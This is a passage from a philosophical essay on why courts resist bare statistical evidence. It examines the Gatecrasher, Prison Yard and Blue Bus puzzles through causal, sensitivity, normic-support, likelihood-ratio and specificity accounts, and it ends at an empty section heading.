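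Thorn's test for artificial classes does somewhat better than naturalness. Rat knows the fraction of sumans only because she started from the fraction of Sims and corrected it for the few people with C. Her calculation treats those people separately, and she knows that she is one of them, so the test excludes the figure for sumans and keeps the figure for Sims. The test avoids Weatherson's symmetry because it depends on how Rat got her numbers, not on how she defined her terms. Its weakness is that her conclusion then depends on who did the counting. If strangers who thought in terms of sumans had taken a census and told Rat only their total, the test would let her use it, and she would draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts about the population, that she was almost certainly human.

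In the warehouse, by contrast, it doesn't matter who does the counting or what terms they use. An investigator who hears only that about 70 of the workers are turned, but who also knows that the foreman drew 30 names by lot, will still give Alex a probability of 30%. He knows the scar is irrelevant because the thieves were chosen by lot. He also knows the alibi is relevant, because he has some idea of how people come to have alibis and why a thief would find it harder to get one.

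## Is evidence specific when it is caused by the fact or tracks it?

The investigator in the warehouse knows something about how his evidence came about. Where Alex spent the night helps to explain what his friend remembers, whereas the scar on his hand played no part in the draw. Several philosophers have proposed that evidence is specific either when it causes or is caused by the fact at issue, or when it would have been different if the fact had been different. They developed these proposals to solve legal puzzles in which a base rate makes a verdict probably correct but most people would still refuse to give it.

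### Gatecrasher, Prison Yard and Blue Bus

L. Jonathan Cohen published the Gatecrasher puzzle in 1977. Of 1,000 spectators at a rodeo, 501 did not pay. Nobody issued tickets, so no spectator can prove that he paid. The organisers sue one spectator, John, and can show only that he was there. A civil claim normally succeeds if it is more probable than not, and the probability that John did not pay is 50.1%. But *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* (Blome-Tillmann, 2015) points out that if the organisers can win against John, they can win against every other spectator on the same evidence, including those who paid.

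Law professor Charles Nesson's Prison Yard example raises the probability to a level that might satisfy a criminal court. In the version discussed in Gardiner's *Legal Burdens of Proof and Statistical Evidence*, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard. Security footage shows the other prisoner standing against the wall, but nobody can tell who he is. Each of the hundred is therefore 99% likely to be guilty.

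Guerra-Pujol (2015), in *Visualizing Probabilistic Proof*, traces Blue Bus to a Massachusetts case in which a bus forced a woman off the road at about one in the morning. She could not identify the bus, but only one company had a licence to run a bus line on that street. In 1945 the court accepted that the "mathematical chances" perhaps favoured her but held that this was not enough, because private and chartered buses could also use the street. In 1971 the law professor Laurence Tribe turned the case into a puzzle about a company that operates four-fifths of the blue buses in a town. Later writers have changed the figures to suit their arguments.

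*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher 2012) sets the Blue Bus Company's market share at 70% and adds a second version of the case, in which an eyewitness who is about 70% reliable says that the bus belonged to the company. Courts will find against the company because of the witness but not because of its market share, although the two kinds of evidence are equally likely to be wrong. Gardiner compares a 75% market share with a 70% reliable witness. The witness's testimony still seems the better ground for a verdict, even though it is less reliable.

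Some people think the problem is the quality of the statistics. Schmalbeck (1986), in *The Trouble with Statistical Evidence*, considers a company that runs 60% of a town's taxis. He would narrowly hold it liable for an accident, because otherwise an innocent victim has to bear the loss. He hesitates because 60% is a poor estimate, which ignores which company's drivers have more accidents and which company serves the part of town where it happened. If an estimate that included these factors also came to 60%, he would be more confident in the verdict, even though the probability had not changed. This is a reasonable worry about taxis, but it can't explain Prison Yard, where nobody doubts the figure of 99 in 100.

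### Thomson's causal connection

Schmalbeck was replying to Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986). Lawyers often say that such cases lack "individualized" evidence, and Thomson suspected that the missing element is an appropriate causal connection between the evidence and the defendant's having caused the harm.

Her examples concern the same taxi accident. If a witness says the taxi looked red, its being red would explain why it looked that way to her. If the red taxi company had given its drivers a party that evening and the party had turned into a drunken brawl, the party would help explain the accident. Evidence that precedes the accident can therefore qualify too. If a red taxi hit a parked car four blocks further on and its driver seemed drunk, his drunkenness would be a common cause of both crashes.

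Alex's alibi and the guard's statement about Dana both qualify as specific evidence, because each person's location would explain what the witness reports. The size of a taxi company's fleet does not qualify, because the accident did not cause it and it does not causally explain why the taxi in this accident was red.

Thomson counts some statistics as individualized evidence. Suppose an employer turns down a job applicant, who then shows that the racial make-up of the workforce differs widely from that of the local population. On her view, the statistics qualify because an intention to discriminate would explain both the disparity and the rejection.

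Unlike the random-picking account, this account also gives a reason to treat people who share a DNA profile differently from people who share a shift. The culprit's profile produced the trace at the scene, but nobody's shift produced any of the evidence against him.

But Thomson also requires that the evidence be explained by something that distinguishes the defendant from everyone else, which makes DNA matches harder to classify. In one of her cases, a witness reports seeing a killer with four rare features, and 100 men in the world have all four, including the defendant, Mullins. The features explain what the witness saw, but they don't distinguish Mullins from the other 99 men. Thomson therefore counts the statement as individualized evidence only that a man of that description did it. If the witness also reports that the killer had a single eye in the middle of his forehead, and Mullins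 is the only such man alive, the statement becomes individualized evidence against Mullins.

Gardiner thinks this condition is too strong, because evidence can be about a person without identifying him uniquely. The island problem supports her. Tom's match multiplied his odds of guilt by 100, although we would expect one other islander to share the trait. Under Thomson's condition, whether his match is individualized evidence depends on the number of islanders.

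Yet without some such condition, the account treats some general evidence as specific. If Alex is a thief, the foreman's draw caused him to become one. A report of the draw is therefore evidence of a cause, like a report of the drivers' party, but it is also a very clear example of general evidence. Thomson could answer that drawing 30 names gave every worker the same chance, and that only the drawing of Alex's own name, which nobody remembers, would explain why he in particular took part. That is a good answer, but it relies on requiring something that distinguishes Alex from his colleagues, since the draw already meets the requirement of a cause.

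*Proof Paradoxes* sets out a related objection from the legal scholar Mike Redmayne, who argued that even bare statistics can have the kind of causal connection Thomson requires, because a company with more buses on the road will tend to cause more accidents. *Proof Paradoxes* defends Thomson with a more exact theory of causation, taken from the philosopher James Woodward, and denies that ownership figures alone justify conclusions about accident rates. That denial resembles Schmalbeck's complaint about taxis, and neither helps with Prison Yard.

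Blome-Tillmann gives an example in which the causation is reversed. Hannah climbs the fence at a rodeo, and people waiting in line see her and follow. The organisers later pick her at random and sue her, with no evidence except the number of people who didn't pay. Her act made that number high, but the case against her seems no better than the case against John.

Thomson's paper suggests a reply, because she judges the causal connection by the facts the court has. The accident victim says she saw a taxi. If her eyes could recognise only red taxis, her statement would be individualized evidence that the taxi was red, but Thomson sets this possibility aside because nobody has reason to believe it. Similarly, the court has no reason to believe that Hannah started anything.

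A similar reading helps with a more serious objection, which Blome-Tillmann and Gardiner both raise. If John is innocent, his guilt cannot have caused a witness to accuse him. Taken literally, Thomson's account therefore implies that there is never individualized evidence against an innocent person, and that a court always breaks the rules when it convicts one on strong but misleading evidence. But Thomson usually writes of the "putative" fact, so we can take her to require only that the defendant's guilt would explain the evidence if he were guilty.

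But this weaker requirement does not provide the guarantee that Thomson valued in a causal connection. She compares two people who believe that a friend will lose a lottery. Alfred believes it because Bert has only five of the 100 tickets. He has a 95% chance of being right, but if he is right, he is merely lucky. Alice believes it because the seller tore up the stub of Bertha's only ticket, so it cannot be drawn and Alice is not merely lucky to be right. Thomson thinks a jury should be in Alice's position, or should at least think it sufficiently probable that they are. But a causal connection that may not exist cannot guarantee that the defendant is guilty, and as Gardiner observes, jurors cannot know whether his guilt caused the evidence unless they already know that he is guilty.

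### Sensitivity

Enoch and colleagues also start from lotteries, but they ask what would have happened if the belief that a ticket had lost were false. One person holds a ticket in a lottery with a million tickets. The draw has taken place, and her only reason for believing she has lost is the odds. Another person holds a ticket in a smaller lottery and has read the winning numbers in a newspaper. Allowing for misprints, her chance of having won is also one in a million. Most people would say that only the second person knows she has lost.

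Enoch and colleagues explain the difference with a property called sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. If the second ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its numbers. If the first had won, its owner would still have believed that she had lost, because the odds would have been the same.

A finding based on the bus witness's testimony is sensitive, because she would probably not have named Blue Bus if the bus had belonged to another company. A belief in Alex's innocence based on his alibi is also sensitive, because his friend would probably not have vouched for him if he had been at the warehouse. A finding based on the Blue Bus Company's market share is not sensitive, because the share would have been 70% whoever owned the bus.

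In Blome-Tillmann's main counterexample, a woman called Sarah passes a stadium on her way to watch the match at a pub. She sees people getting in without paying and joins them. A security camera photographs her, and 70% of the people in the stadium did not pay. If she had not gatecrashed, she would have gone on to the pub and nobody would have sued her. A finding against her is therefore sensitive, yet the court has the same kind of evidence against her as against John.

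The original Gatecrasher has the same problem because of its numbers. Suppose John is one of the 501 gatecrashers. If he had paid, only 500 of the 1,000 spectators would have been gatecrashers, the probability that he was one would have been exactly 50%, and a court applying the civil standard strictly would have dismissed the claim. A correct finding against any of the 501 is therefore sensitive. The problem disappears with 700 gatecrashers, since 699 would have been enough for the same verdict.

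A defender of sensitivity can hold Sarah's attendance fixed and ask what the court would have believed if she had been in the stadium and had paid. It would have believed the same thing, so the finding against her is not sensitive. Blome-Tillmann considers a reply of this kind, which specifies the method the court uses to form its belief, and objects that we can describe that method in more than one way. If we describe it as relying on photographs of Sarah, the finding is insensitive, but if we describe it as relying on photographs of whoever attended, the finding is sensitive, because without the crime the photographs would have shown other people. The screening-off criterion had the same weakness, since its result for Alex's shift depended on what the investigators already knew.

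Another of his objections uses the word "actually". If John gatecrashed, then it is true in every possible situation that he gatecrashed in the actual one, so the belief that he actually gatecrashed could not have been false and is trivially sensitive. A court could therefore find him liable for actually gatecrashing but not for gatecrashing. Blome-Tillmann argues that the obvious repair, excluding beliefs that could not have been false, would also exclude an expert's evidence about a theorem of probability. The objection shows that the definition needs more care, but it does little to undermine the idea behind the definition.

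Eyewitness testimony can also be insensitive. Smith (2018), in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, imagines a witness with a secret grudge who would have blamed the Blue Bus Company whatever she saw, though the bus was in fact one of theirs. A court that doesn't know about the grudge still does nothing wrong by accepting her statement. False findings are never sensitive, because if the court wrongly believes that the bus was a Blue Bus, the actual situation is already one in which the belief is false and the court still holds it.

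Enoch and colleagues grant that bad testimony can fail the sensitivity test, but reply that the important contrast is with statistical evidence, which fails it even when it is good. They claim only that sensitivity captures the distinction often enough in central cases. Their later argument, that sensitivity matters to the law because of incentives, requires no more than this. Blome-Tillmann answers that if Gatecrasher is a central case, Sarah's case is too.

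Smith adds that a court could not apply the test. In his example, people carry 100 televisions out of a shop during a riot, and only one of the televisions has been paid for. The police stop Joe with a television and have no other evidence against him. If Joe is an opportunistic looter, the evidence is sensitive, because if he had not stolen the television, he would have gone home without one. If he is the customer who paid, the evidence is insensitive. The court would therefore have to decide whether Joe was guilty before it could tell whether the evidence against him was sensitive.

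### Errors that call for an explanation

Smith's alternative depends only on the evidence before the court. In his terms, evidence normically supports a claim if it would take more explanation for the evidence to be true and the claim false than for both to be true. If a witness says that the bus was a Blue Bus and it was not, something went wrong. Perhaps she lied, or another company's bus carried the Blue Bus logo. But if 90% of the buses are Blue Buses and this one was not, nothing went wrong, because it just happened to be one of the other 10%.

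Alex's alibi provides normic support for his innocence, because if he was at the warehouse, there must be some explanation for his friend's statement. The account also deals well with the cases that were problems for sensitivity. The witness with a grudge gives normic support whether or not she is telling the truth, since a false statement would have an explanation even if nobody discovered it. The statistical evidence about Sarah gives no normic support, because she might have been one of the 30% who paid, and that would have needed no special explanation.

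In *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox*, Blome-Tillmann argues that statistics can provide normic support too. He reports that climate change threatens 98% of insects but not the bark beetle, and this exception calls for an explanation. He thinks Smith's examples are persuasive only because they involve random picking. If we pick an insect at random and get a bark beetle, we don't need to explain why we picked an unthreatened one.

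In his legal counterexample, the defendant is not picked at random. At a bullfight, 700 of the 1,000 spectators did not pay, and leaflets in the arena show that opponents of bullfighting organised the gatecrashing. The organisers of the bullfight sue Luis, a 22-year-old student of political science. Surveys show that 86% of people aged 20 to 25 disapprove of bullfighting, as do 83% of people with his kind of academic background. If Luis gatecrashed, the protest explains why he was there, whereas if he paid, we need some other explanation, perhaps that his sister was performing. The statistics therefore provide normic support for the claim that he gatecrashed, but a finding against him still seems wrong.

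The example is weaker than it looks. In the same survey, 14% of people Luis's age do not disapprove of bullfighting. If he is one of them and bought a seat, we could ask how he came to enjoy bullfights, but we could ask that about any paying spectator. Smith could say that Luis just happens to be in the minority.

This defence depends heavily on which facts need a special explanation, and Enoch and colleagues complain that nobody has an illuminating account of which facts those are. Gardiner, who is broadly sympathetic to normic support, agrees that the need for explanation is a poor foundation for it. She treats that need as a characteristic feature of a more basic relation between evidence and what normally follows from it. She notes that this relation also needs refining. Grass is green in nearly all normal circumstances, so any irrelevant fact, such as the shape of a polar bear's paws,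 would provide normic support for the claim that it is green.

A witness with a known error rate raises a further difficulty. In one of Gardiner's cases, tests show that an accident victim identifies the colour of a taxi correctly 70% of the time under the conditions of the accident. If she is wrong about this taxi, it isn't obvious that her mistake needs a special explanation, because she is wrong 30% of the time in those conditions. Some fact about the light or her eyes might explain each mistake, but some fact about the movement of the balls explains each lottery result too, so having such an explanation doesn't distinguish the two. The better we know her error rate, the more her mistakes resemble lottery results, yet a court would surely still listen to her.

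### Safety and relevant alternatives

A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. Duncan Pritchard has used this idea to explain what is wrong with bare statistical evidence, and Michael Pardo has argued that safety matters more to the law than sensitivity does. A losing lottery ticket could easily have won, however long the odds, because the balls only had to move slightly differently. Likewise, the bus that caused the accident could easily have belonged to another company. More would have to be different for a careful eyewitness or an honest alibi witness to be wrong.

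*Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (Enoch and Spectre, 2019) questions whether safety has the value that Pardo sees in it. Safety also shares a limitation with sensitivity. A safe belief has to be true, so a mistaken verdict cannot be safe, however good the evidence for it. And some findings that rest on a base rate are safe. Suppose John has climbed the fence at every rodeo for ten years and would never consider paying. The organisers' belief that he gatecrashed could not easily have been false, although they know nothing about his habits and have only the number of people who did not pay. A defender of safety could again describe the court's method more broadly, so that it includes findings against other spectators, but would then have to say how broadly.

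Blome-Tillmann also uses David Lewis's account of knowledge to describe the contrast in terms of ruling out alternatives. Evidence rules out a possibility if we would not have had that evidence had the possibility been actual. It only has to rule out the relevant ways a claim could be false. A reliable eyewitness or alibi usually does this, because we can ignore far-fetched possibilities such as an unknown twin. A base rate never does, because the possibility that John paid is relevant and fits everything the organisers have shown.

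This idea fits Prison Yard particularly well. The same footage that incriminates the prisoners also shows an innocent man, and a court can hardly ignore the possibility that he is the defendant. But the account needs a rule for deciding which possibilities are relevant, and a probability threshold would not work. The prisoner on trial has a 1% chance of being the innocent man, while the tested witness has a 30% chance of being wrong. To accept her statement and reject the case against the prisoner, we would have to ignore the 30% chance of error and take account of the 1% chance.

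### Roush's likelihood ratio of one

Roush, in *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics*, thinks ordinary probability can explain the puzzles if we look at the likelihood ratio as well as the final probability of guilt. She defines a bare statistic as a single base rate for a population to which the defendant belongs.

She compares two inspectors at a factory where one widget in 1,000 is defective. One relies on this base rate and approves every widget. The other does not know the base rate and starts from even odds, but uses a detector that is wrong once in 1,000 times, for good and defective widgets alike. Both can be 99.9% confident in any widget they approve, and each will make about 1,000 mistakes in a million widgets. But the first inspector will approve all 1,000 defective widgets, while the second will approve about one of them and reject about 999 good ones.

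The first inspector's method gives the same result whether a widget is good or defective, so its likelihood ratio is one. The detector's ratio is 0.999/0.001, or 999. In an unusual batch of 10,000 widgets where half are defective, the first inspector makes 5,000 mistakes and the second makes about ten.

In the same way, a court that convicts on the base rate in Prison Yard is certain to convict the innocent prisoner if he comes to trial. An eyewitness may be wrong fairly often, but her false positive rate would be 100% only if she would accuse the defendant whatever she saw, and no court would rely on her if it knew that. An alibi is also well above this standard. Alex's was ten times as likely if he was innocent as if he was guilty.

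Roush's analysis gives an exact meaning to the complaint that nothing in the evidence distinguishes John from the spectators who paid. It does not follow that the base rate is worthless as evidence, and Roush accepts in a note that it can make guilt more probable. Suppose that before prison officials watch the footage, they think each prisoner had a probability r of joining the attack, independently of the others. If a particular prisoner took part, exactly 98 of the other 99 must have done so. If he did not, all 99 must have. The likelihood ratio of the footage is therefore

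$$\frac{99(1-r)r^{98}}{r^{99}}=\frac{99(1-r)}{r}$$

Multiplying this by the prior odds, r/(1 − r), gives odds of 99 to 1 whatever r was. If r was one half, the footage multiplied his odds of guilt by 99, and it did the same for every other prisoner. That makes it general evidence on the working account, even though its likelihood ratio is far from one. The policy of convicting anybody who was in the yard, by contrast, has a likelihood ratio of one.

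Even that ratio depends on whom we compare. Suppose the rodeo took place in a town of 10,000 people, and all 1,000 spectators live there. All 501 gatecrashers attended, as did 499 of the other 9,499 residents. The table compares John's attendance with a witness's statement and with the earlier version of the warehouse case in which 24 of the 30 thieves worked on the night shift.

| Evidence | Comparison group | Probability if guilty | Probability if innocent | Likelihood ratio |
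|---|---|---|---|---|
| John was at the rodeo | Everyone in the town | 100% | 5.3% | 19 |
| John was at the rodeo | Spectators | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| A witness who is right 70% of the time says John climbed the fence | Spectators | 70% | 30% | 2.3 |
| A worker was on the night shift | All warehouse workers | 80% | 23% | 3.5 |

John's attendance is much stronger evidence than the witness's statement if we start with everyone in the town, but it is no evidence at all if we start with the spectators. Roush can fairly say that his attendance is not in dispute and that the court only needs to know whether he paid. But this does not help with the night shift, which has a higher likelihood ratio than the witness even though a case based on a worker's shift would seem as bare as the case against John. A likelihood ratio of one therefore explains the part of the intuition that the court has learned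 nothing to set John apart from the other spectators, but not why people also resist statistics that do set some suspects apart.

### Is all evidence general?

Frederick Schauer, in his 2003 book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, objected that all evidence rests on generalisations. An eyewitness's statement counts as evidence only because people who make such statements are usually right, and a DNA match counts only because few people share the profile. Even Tribe, who argued against using mathematical proof at trial, wrote in 1971 that all factual evidence is ultimately "statistical". Guerra-Pujol applies the point to the woman whom the bus forced off the road. Even if she had identified the bus, she could have been mistaken.

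Enoch and colleagues describe the difficulty. Of every 100 buses that the witness in their example identifies as Blue Buses, about 30 belong to other companies. The bus in the accident is in that set and also in the set of all buses in the area, 30% of which belong to other companies. It is hard to see why a court may rely on the first figure but not the second.

Thomson had already replied to an earlier form of this objection, and she was willing to grant that all evidence is ultimately statistical. Our confidence that a taxi looked red because it was red should depend on how often taxis of other colours look red to such a witness at night. But these statistics support a claim about what caused the witness's belief, so someone who insists on individualized evidence can consistently accept them. They need not think that individualized evidence makes a verdict more probable.

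Suppose the witness names the right company 70% of the time whichever bus she sees. If the Blue Bus Company runs half the buses and she says the bus was theirs, the probability that she is right is 70%. If it runs only one bus in ten, the probability is 0.07/(0.07 + 0.27), or about 21%. This probability depends partly on the companies' market shares, but we can expect her accuracy to stay the same if the companies buy or sell buses, because it depends on the light, her eyesight and her honesty.

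This gives Thomson a difference between the two generalisations, but it does not always separate specific from general evidence. Burglars are more likely than other people to have an earlier conviction for burglary, and this too could stay true if the number of burglars changed. A lasting habit of burglary would explain both the old burglary and the new one, just as the driver's drunkenness explained both crashes. An earlier conviction therefore seems to qualify as individualized evidence on Thomson's account, even though the usual argument for using it relies on a base rate. Schauer returned in 2021 to the question of whether evidence concerns a specified act. The drunk driver hit the parked car shortly after the first accident and four blocks away, which connects him with that accident in particular, but a ten-year-old conviction for burglary could count in much the same way against a man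 for every burglary in the city since.

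## Does the answer depend on how specific the hypothesis is?

Some writers hold that specificity is a relation between evidence and a hypothesis, not a feature of the evidence alone. On their view, an old burglary conviction can strongly support the claim that a man has committed a burglary but do little to support the claim that he broke into a particular house last Tuesday. Bare statistics then seem inadequate because they support only the first kind of claim, and a court needs the second.

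### One spectator and 501 entries

At the rodeo, where 501 of the 1,000 spectators did not pay, John is 50.1% likely to be a gatecrasher. Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, objects that courts start with an act and ask whether a person did it, rather than starting with a person and asking whether he has done something wrong. Each gatecrasher got in at a different moment. If the organisers sue John over one particular entry, say the one over the north fence at ten past two, the probability that he made it is 1 in 1,000, because any of the spectators could have.

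The two figures are consistent. John got in only once, so at most one of the 501 possible accusations can be true, and their probabilities add up to 501 × 0.001 = 0.501. In Prison Yard, the probability of guilt likewise falls from 99% to 1% if the prosecutor charges a prisoner with inflicting the only knife wound.

To show that people already think this way, Schauer describes a city with ten recent burglaries. Sam tells five witnesses in a bar that he committed one of them, and refuses to say more. Sam is almost certainly a burglar, but Schauer expects most people to agree that a court cannot convict him without knowing which burglary he committed.

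The comparison with Sam is less convincing than it looks. Suppose John admits that he didn't pay but cannot remember where he climbed in. Nobody can link him to any one of the 501 entries with a probability above 1 in 501, yet the organisers would surely win, because he owes them the price of a ticket however he got in. If his admission is enough without identifying a particular entry, the failure to identify one cannot be what is wrong with the base rate. Sam's case is different because the ten burglaries have different victims, and a court would have to decide whose house he robbed.

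Schauer accepts that his analysis does not resolve Blue Bus. One bus caused one accident at a known time and place, so the act is already specific, yet the company's market share still seems a poor reason to hold it liable. He treats this as a separate paradox, in which the description of the defendant is too vague, and leaves it unsolved. But people seem to resist the verdicts in both paradoxes for much the same reason, so an explanation that covers only one is probably incomplete.

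He also doubts whether the law should always require proof of a particular act. Suppose four women accuse a man of sexual assault, and each accusation is 80% likely to be true. If proof beyond reasonable doubt requires more than 90%, four juries, each hearing one accusation, should all acquit him. But if the accusations are independent, the probability that at least one is true is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.84%. If the accusations were instead either all true or all false, that probability would be 80%.

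In another of Schauer's examples, Susan drives 130 miles in 105 minutes on a road with a limit of 65 miles per hour. Her average speed is about 74, so she must have been speeding somewhere, and Schauer suspects that most people would let the police fine her without saying where. In a second version, she drives 100 miles in exactly two hours on a road with a limit of 50 miles per hour and five stop signs. She must have either sped or ignored a stop sign, and he expects people to be less willing to punish her. He concludes that the law is right to require proof of a specific type of offence, but that the case for requiring proof of a specific instance is weaker.

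This conclusion undermines Schauer's treatment of Gatecrasher, where all 501 entries are of the same type. If the police need not say where Susan was speeding, it is unclear why the organisers must say where John climbed in. Schauer could answer that Susan is certainly guilty of something, whereas suing every spectator would certainly penalise innocent people. That is a good reason to treat the cases differently, but it concerns the risk of error rather than how specific the charge is.

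### He took part, but what did he do?

Di Bello, in *When Statistical Evidence Is not Specific Enough*, develops a similar idea about the account of the crime that a prosecutor has to prove. In his version of Prison Yard, 99 of 100 factory workers kill a guard, and a poor-quality video shows some of them holding him and others punching him. The evidence makes it 99% likely that the worker on trial took part somehow, but it does not make it likely that he held the guard, that he threw a punch, or that he caused the death, which the prosecutor would need to show for manslaughter.

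Di Bello thinks that a criminal court normally owes a defendant an account of what he did. Evidence is specific enough when it can support an account as detailed as the charge requires. Testimony can fail this test. A witness who saw the defendant running along Fifth Avenue on the day of a robbery there places him near the scene but doesn't describe how he carried out the robbery.

Statistics can pass the test if the charge concerns a pattern. Suppose that unusually many patients die during one nurse's shifts, that the hospital assigns shifts and patients at random, and that investigators have ruled out other explanations. The figures could support a charge of exposing patients to a higher risk, though not a charge of killing any particular patient. DNA statistics also pass. Traces at the scene may show how a burglar got in and what he took, and the DNA match helps to identify him.

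No formula determines how much detail a charge requires. Whether a bank robber used the north or south tunnel may not matter until the defence shows that the defendant could not have reached the north one. This flexibility is sensible, but it weakens the conclusion about the factory case. One of the possible charges is rioting, which Di Bello describes as the use of force by two or more people acting together. He accepts that all 99 workers injured the guard in some way. The prosecution therefore seems to need to prove only that the defendant took part somehow, which is 99% likely. Di Bello replies that the video does not show how much harm each worker did, but that seems to matter more for sentencing than for guilt.

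Di Bello distinguishes two ways evidence can be specific. The factory figures are event-specific, because they concern one attack, but not person-specific, because they apply equally to every worker. In a second example, Feira and Viara are the only customers in a shop when an expensive dress disappears. Feira has stolen from shops before, and people like her steal on 99 of every 100 unsupervised visits, while people like Viara steal on one. These rates are person-specific, because they distinguish Feira from Viara, but not event-specific, because they don't distinguish this visit from any other.

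Di Bello puts Feira at 99 times as likely as Viara to be the thief, but this understates the case against her. If exactly one of them stole, either Feira stole and Viara did not, with probability 0.99 × 0.99, or the reverse happened, with probability 0.01 × 0.01. Feira is therefore 9,801 times as likely as Viara to be the thief.

"Feira took that dress that morning" is a completely specific accusation, and the evidence makes it almost certain, so the evidence supports more than a vague claim. The remaining complaint is that the same rates would apply on any other morning. This complaint is about how the evidence is connected to the theft, which is also what the causal and sensitivity accounts are about. An account based on the relation between evidence and hypothesis therefore hasn't replaced them.

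### Generic and specific guilt

In *Profile Evidence, Fairness, and the Risks of Mistaken Convictions*, Di Bello and O'Neil cite an estimate that people convicted of burglary are 125 times as likely as the general population to commit a burglary. They accepted that such figures can raise the probability of guilt but opposed their use at trial on grounds of fairness. Di Bello and colleagues have since taken the more radical position that profiling evidence is not probative of guilt at all, meaning that it does not raise the probability of the charge.

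They use "profiling evidence" to mean a stable characteristic, such as age, upbringing or criminal record, that is associated with a higher rate of some type of crime. The link must also be causally plausible. This excludes Gatecrasher, because sitting in the stands at a rodeo is connected with gatecrashing only by accident.

Their real example is *United States v. Vue*. In 1992 somebody sent a package of raw opium to an apartment that two brothers of Hmong ancestry rented in Minneapolis. An expert for the prosecution testified that 95% of the area's opium-smuggling cases involved people of Hmong ancestry, who made up 6% of the population. Taken at face value, these figures give a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.06, or about 16. If the package alone made guilt 50% likely, the brothers' ancestry would raise that to about 94%. Di Bello and O'Neil derive a figure of 297 from the same data, but that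 is the ratio of the smuggling rate among Hmong people to the rate among everyone else, not the likelihood ratio by which to multiply the odds. The jury convicted the brothers, but an appeals court reversed the convictions because the prosecution had invited jurors to weigh the brothers' racial and cultural background.

Di Bello and colleagues think that this use of Bayes' theorem confuses two hypotheses. Generic guilt means that the defendant has committed, or will commit, some crime of a certain type. Specific guilt means that he committed the crime in the charge. Their argument has three premises:

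1. The hypothesis of guilt in a criminal trial must be specific, and usually has to cover when, where and how the crime happened.
2. Evidence is probative of guilt only if it raises the probability of that specific hypothesis.
3. Profiling evidence does not raise that probability, or does so only minimally.

They describe the second premise as a concession to opponents who argue from probability theory, and they concentrate on defending the third. One reason to accept the third is that evidence for generic guilt need not be evidence for specific guilt. Suppose a camera films a man breaking into a shop at 10:42. The film proves that he has committed a burglary, but also that he did not commit another one across town at the same minute.

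Di Bello and colleagues take this point too far in one of their own examples. Some fallible evidence makes it 50% likely that the defendant committed this burglary, and infallible evidence then shows that he has committed, or will commit, a burglary somewhere at some time. They say it is unclear whether the combination makes specific guilt more probable. But anyone guilty of this burglary has committed a burglary, so

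$$P(\text{specific}\mid\text{generic})=\frac{P(\text{specific})}{P(\text{generic})}$$

which is higher than the original probability whenever generic guilt was in doubt. If an innocent defendant had a 2% chance of committing some other burglary, the news would have a likelihood ratio of 1/0.02, or 50, and would raise the probability of specific guilt from 50% to 98%.

The formula applies only if all we learn is that the defendant committed some burglary. It does not apply to a conviction for a different burglary, because the defendant's guilt in the present case would not make that conviction certain. The conviction's weight depends on how often burglars reoffend, which a court needs data to judge.

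The distinction seems to match some legal practice. Judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial consider his criminal record, age and employment, and people object less to profiles there. Di Bello and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the question is generic, namely whether he will commit any further offence. They make the same distinction outside court. A person who becomes more alert in a high-crime area is responding to a general risk, but a robbery victim who picks out one of two bystanders because of his ethnicity is accusing him of a particular robbery with no evidence that connects him to it. An equally good explanation is that verdicts and accusations blame someone for a past act, while caution and bail decisions do not.

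### A young man at the scene

Di Bello and colleagues contrast profiles with what they call case-specific evidence. Such evidence and the crime must both belong to particular times and places, with a presumed causal connection between them. The evidence does not have to identify one person. Suppose a witness to a burglary reports seeing a young man at the scene, and a researcher reports that young men commit more burglaries than older men. Either report would count against every young man in the city, but only the witness's report is about that particular burglary.

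A numerical example shows a difference between the two uses of "young man" that the authors do not mention. Suppose that young men are 10% of the city's population and commit 50% of its burglaries. With no other evidence, the researcher's figures make any given young man about five times as likely to be the burglar as an average resident. If a completely reliable witness then reports that the burglar was a young man, he becomes ten times as likely, because the other 90% of residents are ruled out. He would also be ten times as likely if young men committed only 10% of burglaries, or 80%. The report screens off the crime rate. The rate only helped to estimate whether the burglar was a young man, and the report settles that. The rate still matters somewhat if the witness is fallible, but screening off is the best reason to think that the two uses of "young man" differ in kind.

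Other writers distinguish predictive evidence, which makes a later crime more likely, from trace evidence, which the crime leaves behind. Lippke (2008), in *Criminal Record, Character Evidence, and the Criminal Trial*, argues that traces should take priority over a defendant's record and character. Schilling Anderson (2025), in *Knowledge and merely predictive evidence*, holds that a jury can know from predictive evidence that someone is guilty, but that legal proof requires evidence that results from the crime. She compares the jury to a professor who knows that a student will write an excellent paper but must still read it before grading it.

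Di Bello and colleagues reject this explanation because courts accept evidence of motive. A documented quarrel with the victim is predictive, since it makes a later killing more likely, but it is also tied to the facts of the case. Motive is also a problem for *Predictive evidence and unpredictable freedom*, which suggests that criminal courts distrust predictions because they implicitly think culpable conduct requires an unpredictable free will. If that were the whole reason, courts should distrust motives too. Schilling Anderson's view is less vulnerable to this objection, since a motive can be evidence without being proof.

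The two approaches differ most sharply about a future in which computers predict crimes in detail. Di Bello imagines a method that has been right 99.99999% of the time and uses statistical correlations to predict that Mark Ito will rob a particular bank at 4:30 on a particular afternoon. If the robbery then happens exactly as predicted, Di Bello sees no compelling reason not to convict Ito on the statistics alone. Schilling Anderson's requirement would rule out that conviction, because the prediction came before the crime and was not caused by it.

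Motive also raises a problem for the requirement of a particular time and place. The quarrel and the old burglary each happened on a particular day, so having a date doesn't distinguish them. The quarrel is also tied to the victim rather than to the hour of his death, since it would be equally good evidence if somebody had killed him a week later. And if the defendant's old conviction was for burgling the same house, or for picking the same unusual lock, his record looks much more like a motive. The difference seems to be one of degree, and to depend on how many other crimes the same fact would be evidence for. An ordinary conviction would be evidence for far more crimes than a quarrel with one man.

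The presumed causal connection is meant to make the boundary firmer, but causal requirements are hard to state. *Against causal conditions* examines several versions of the requirement that evidence be causally related to the event and finds counterexamples to all but one. The remaining version is unsuited to the purposes philosophers wanted it for.

### The burglary model

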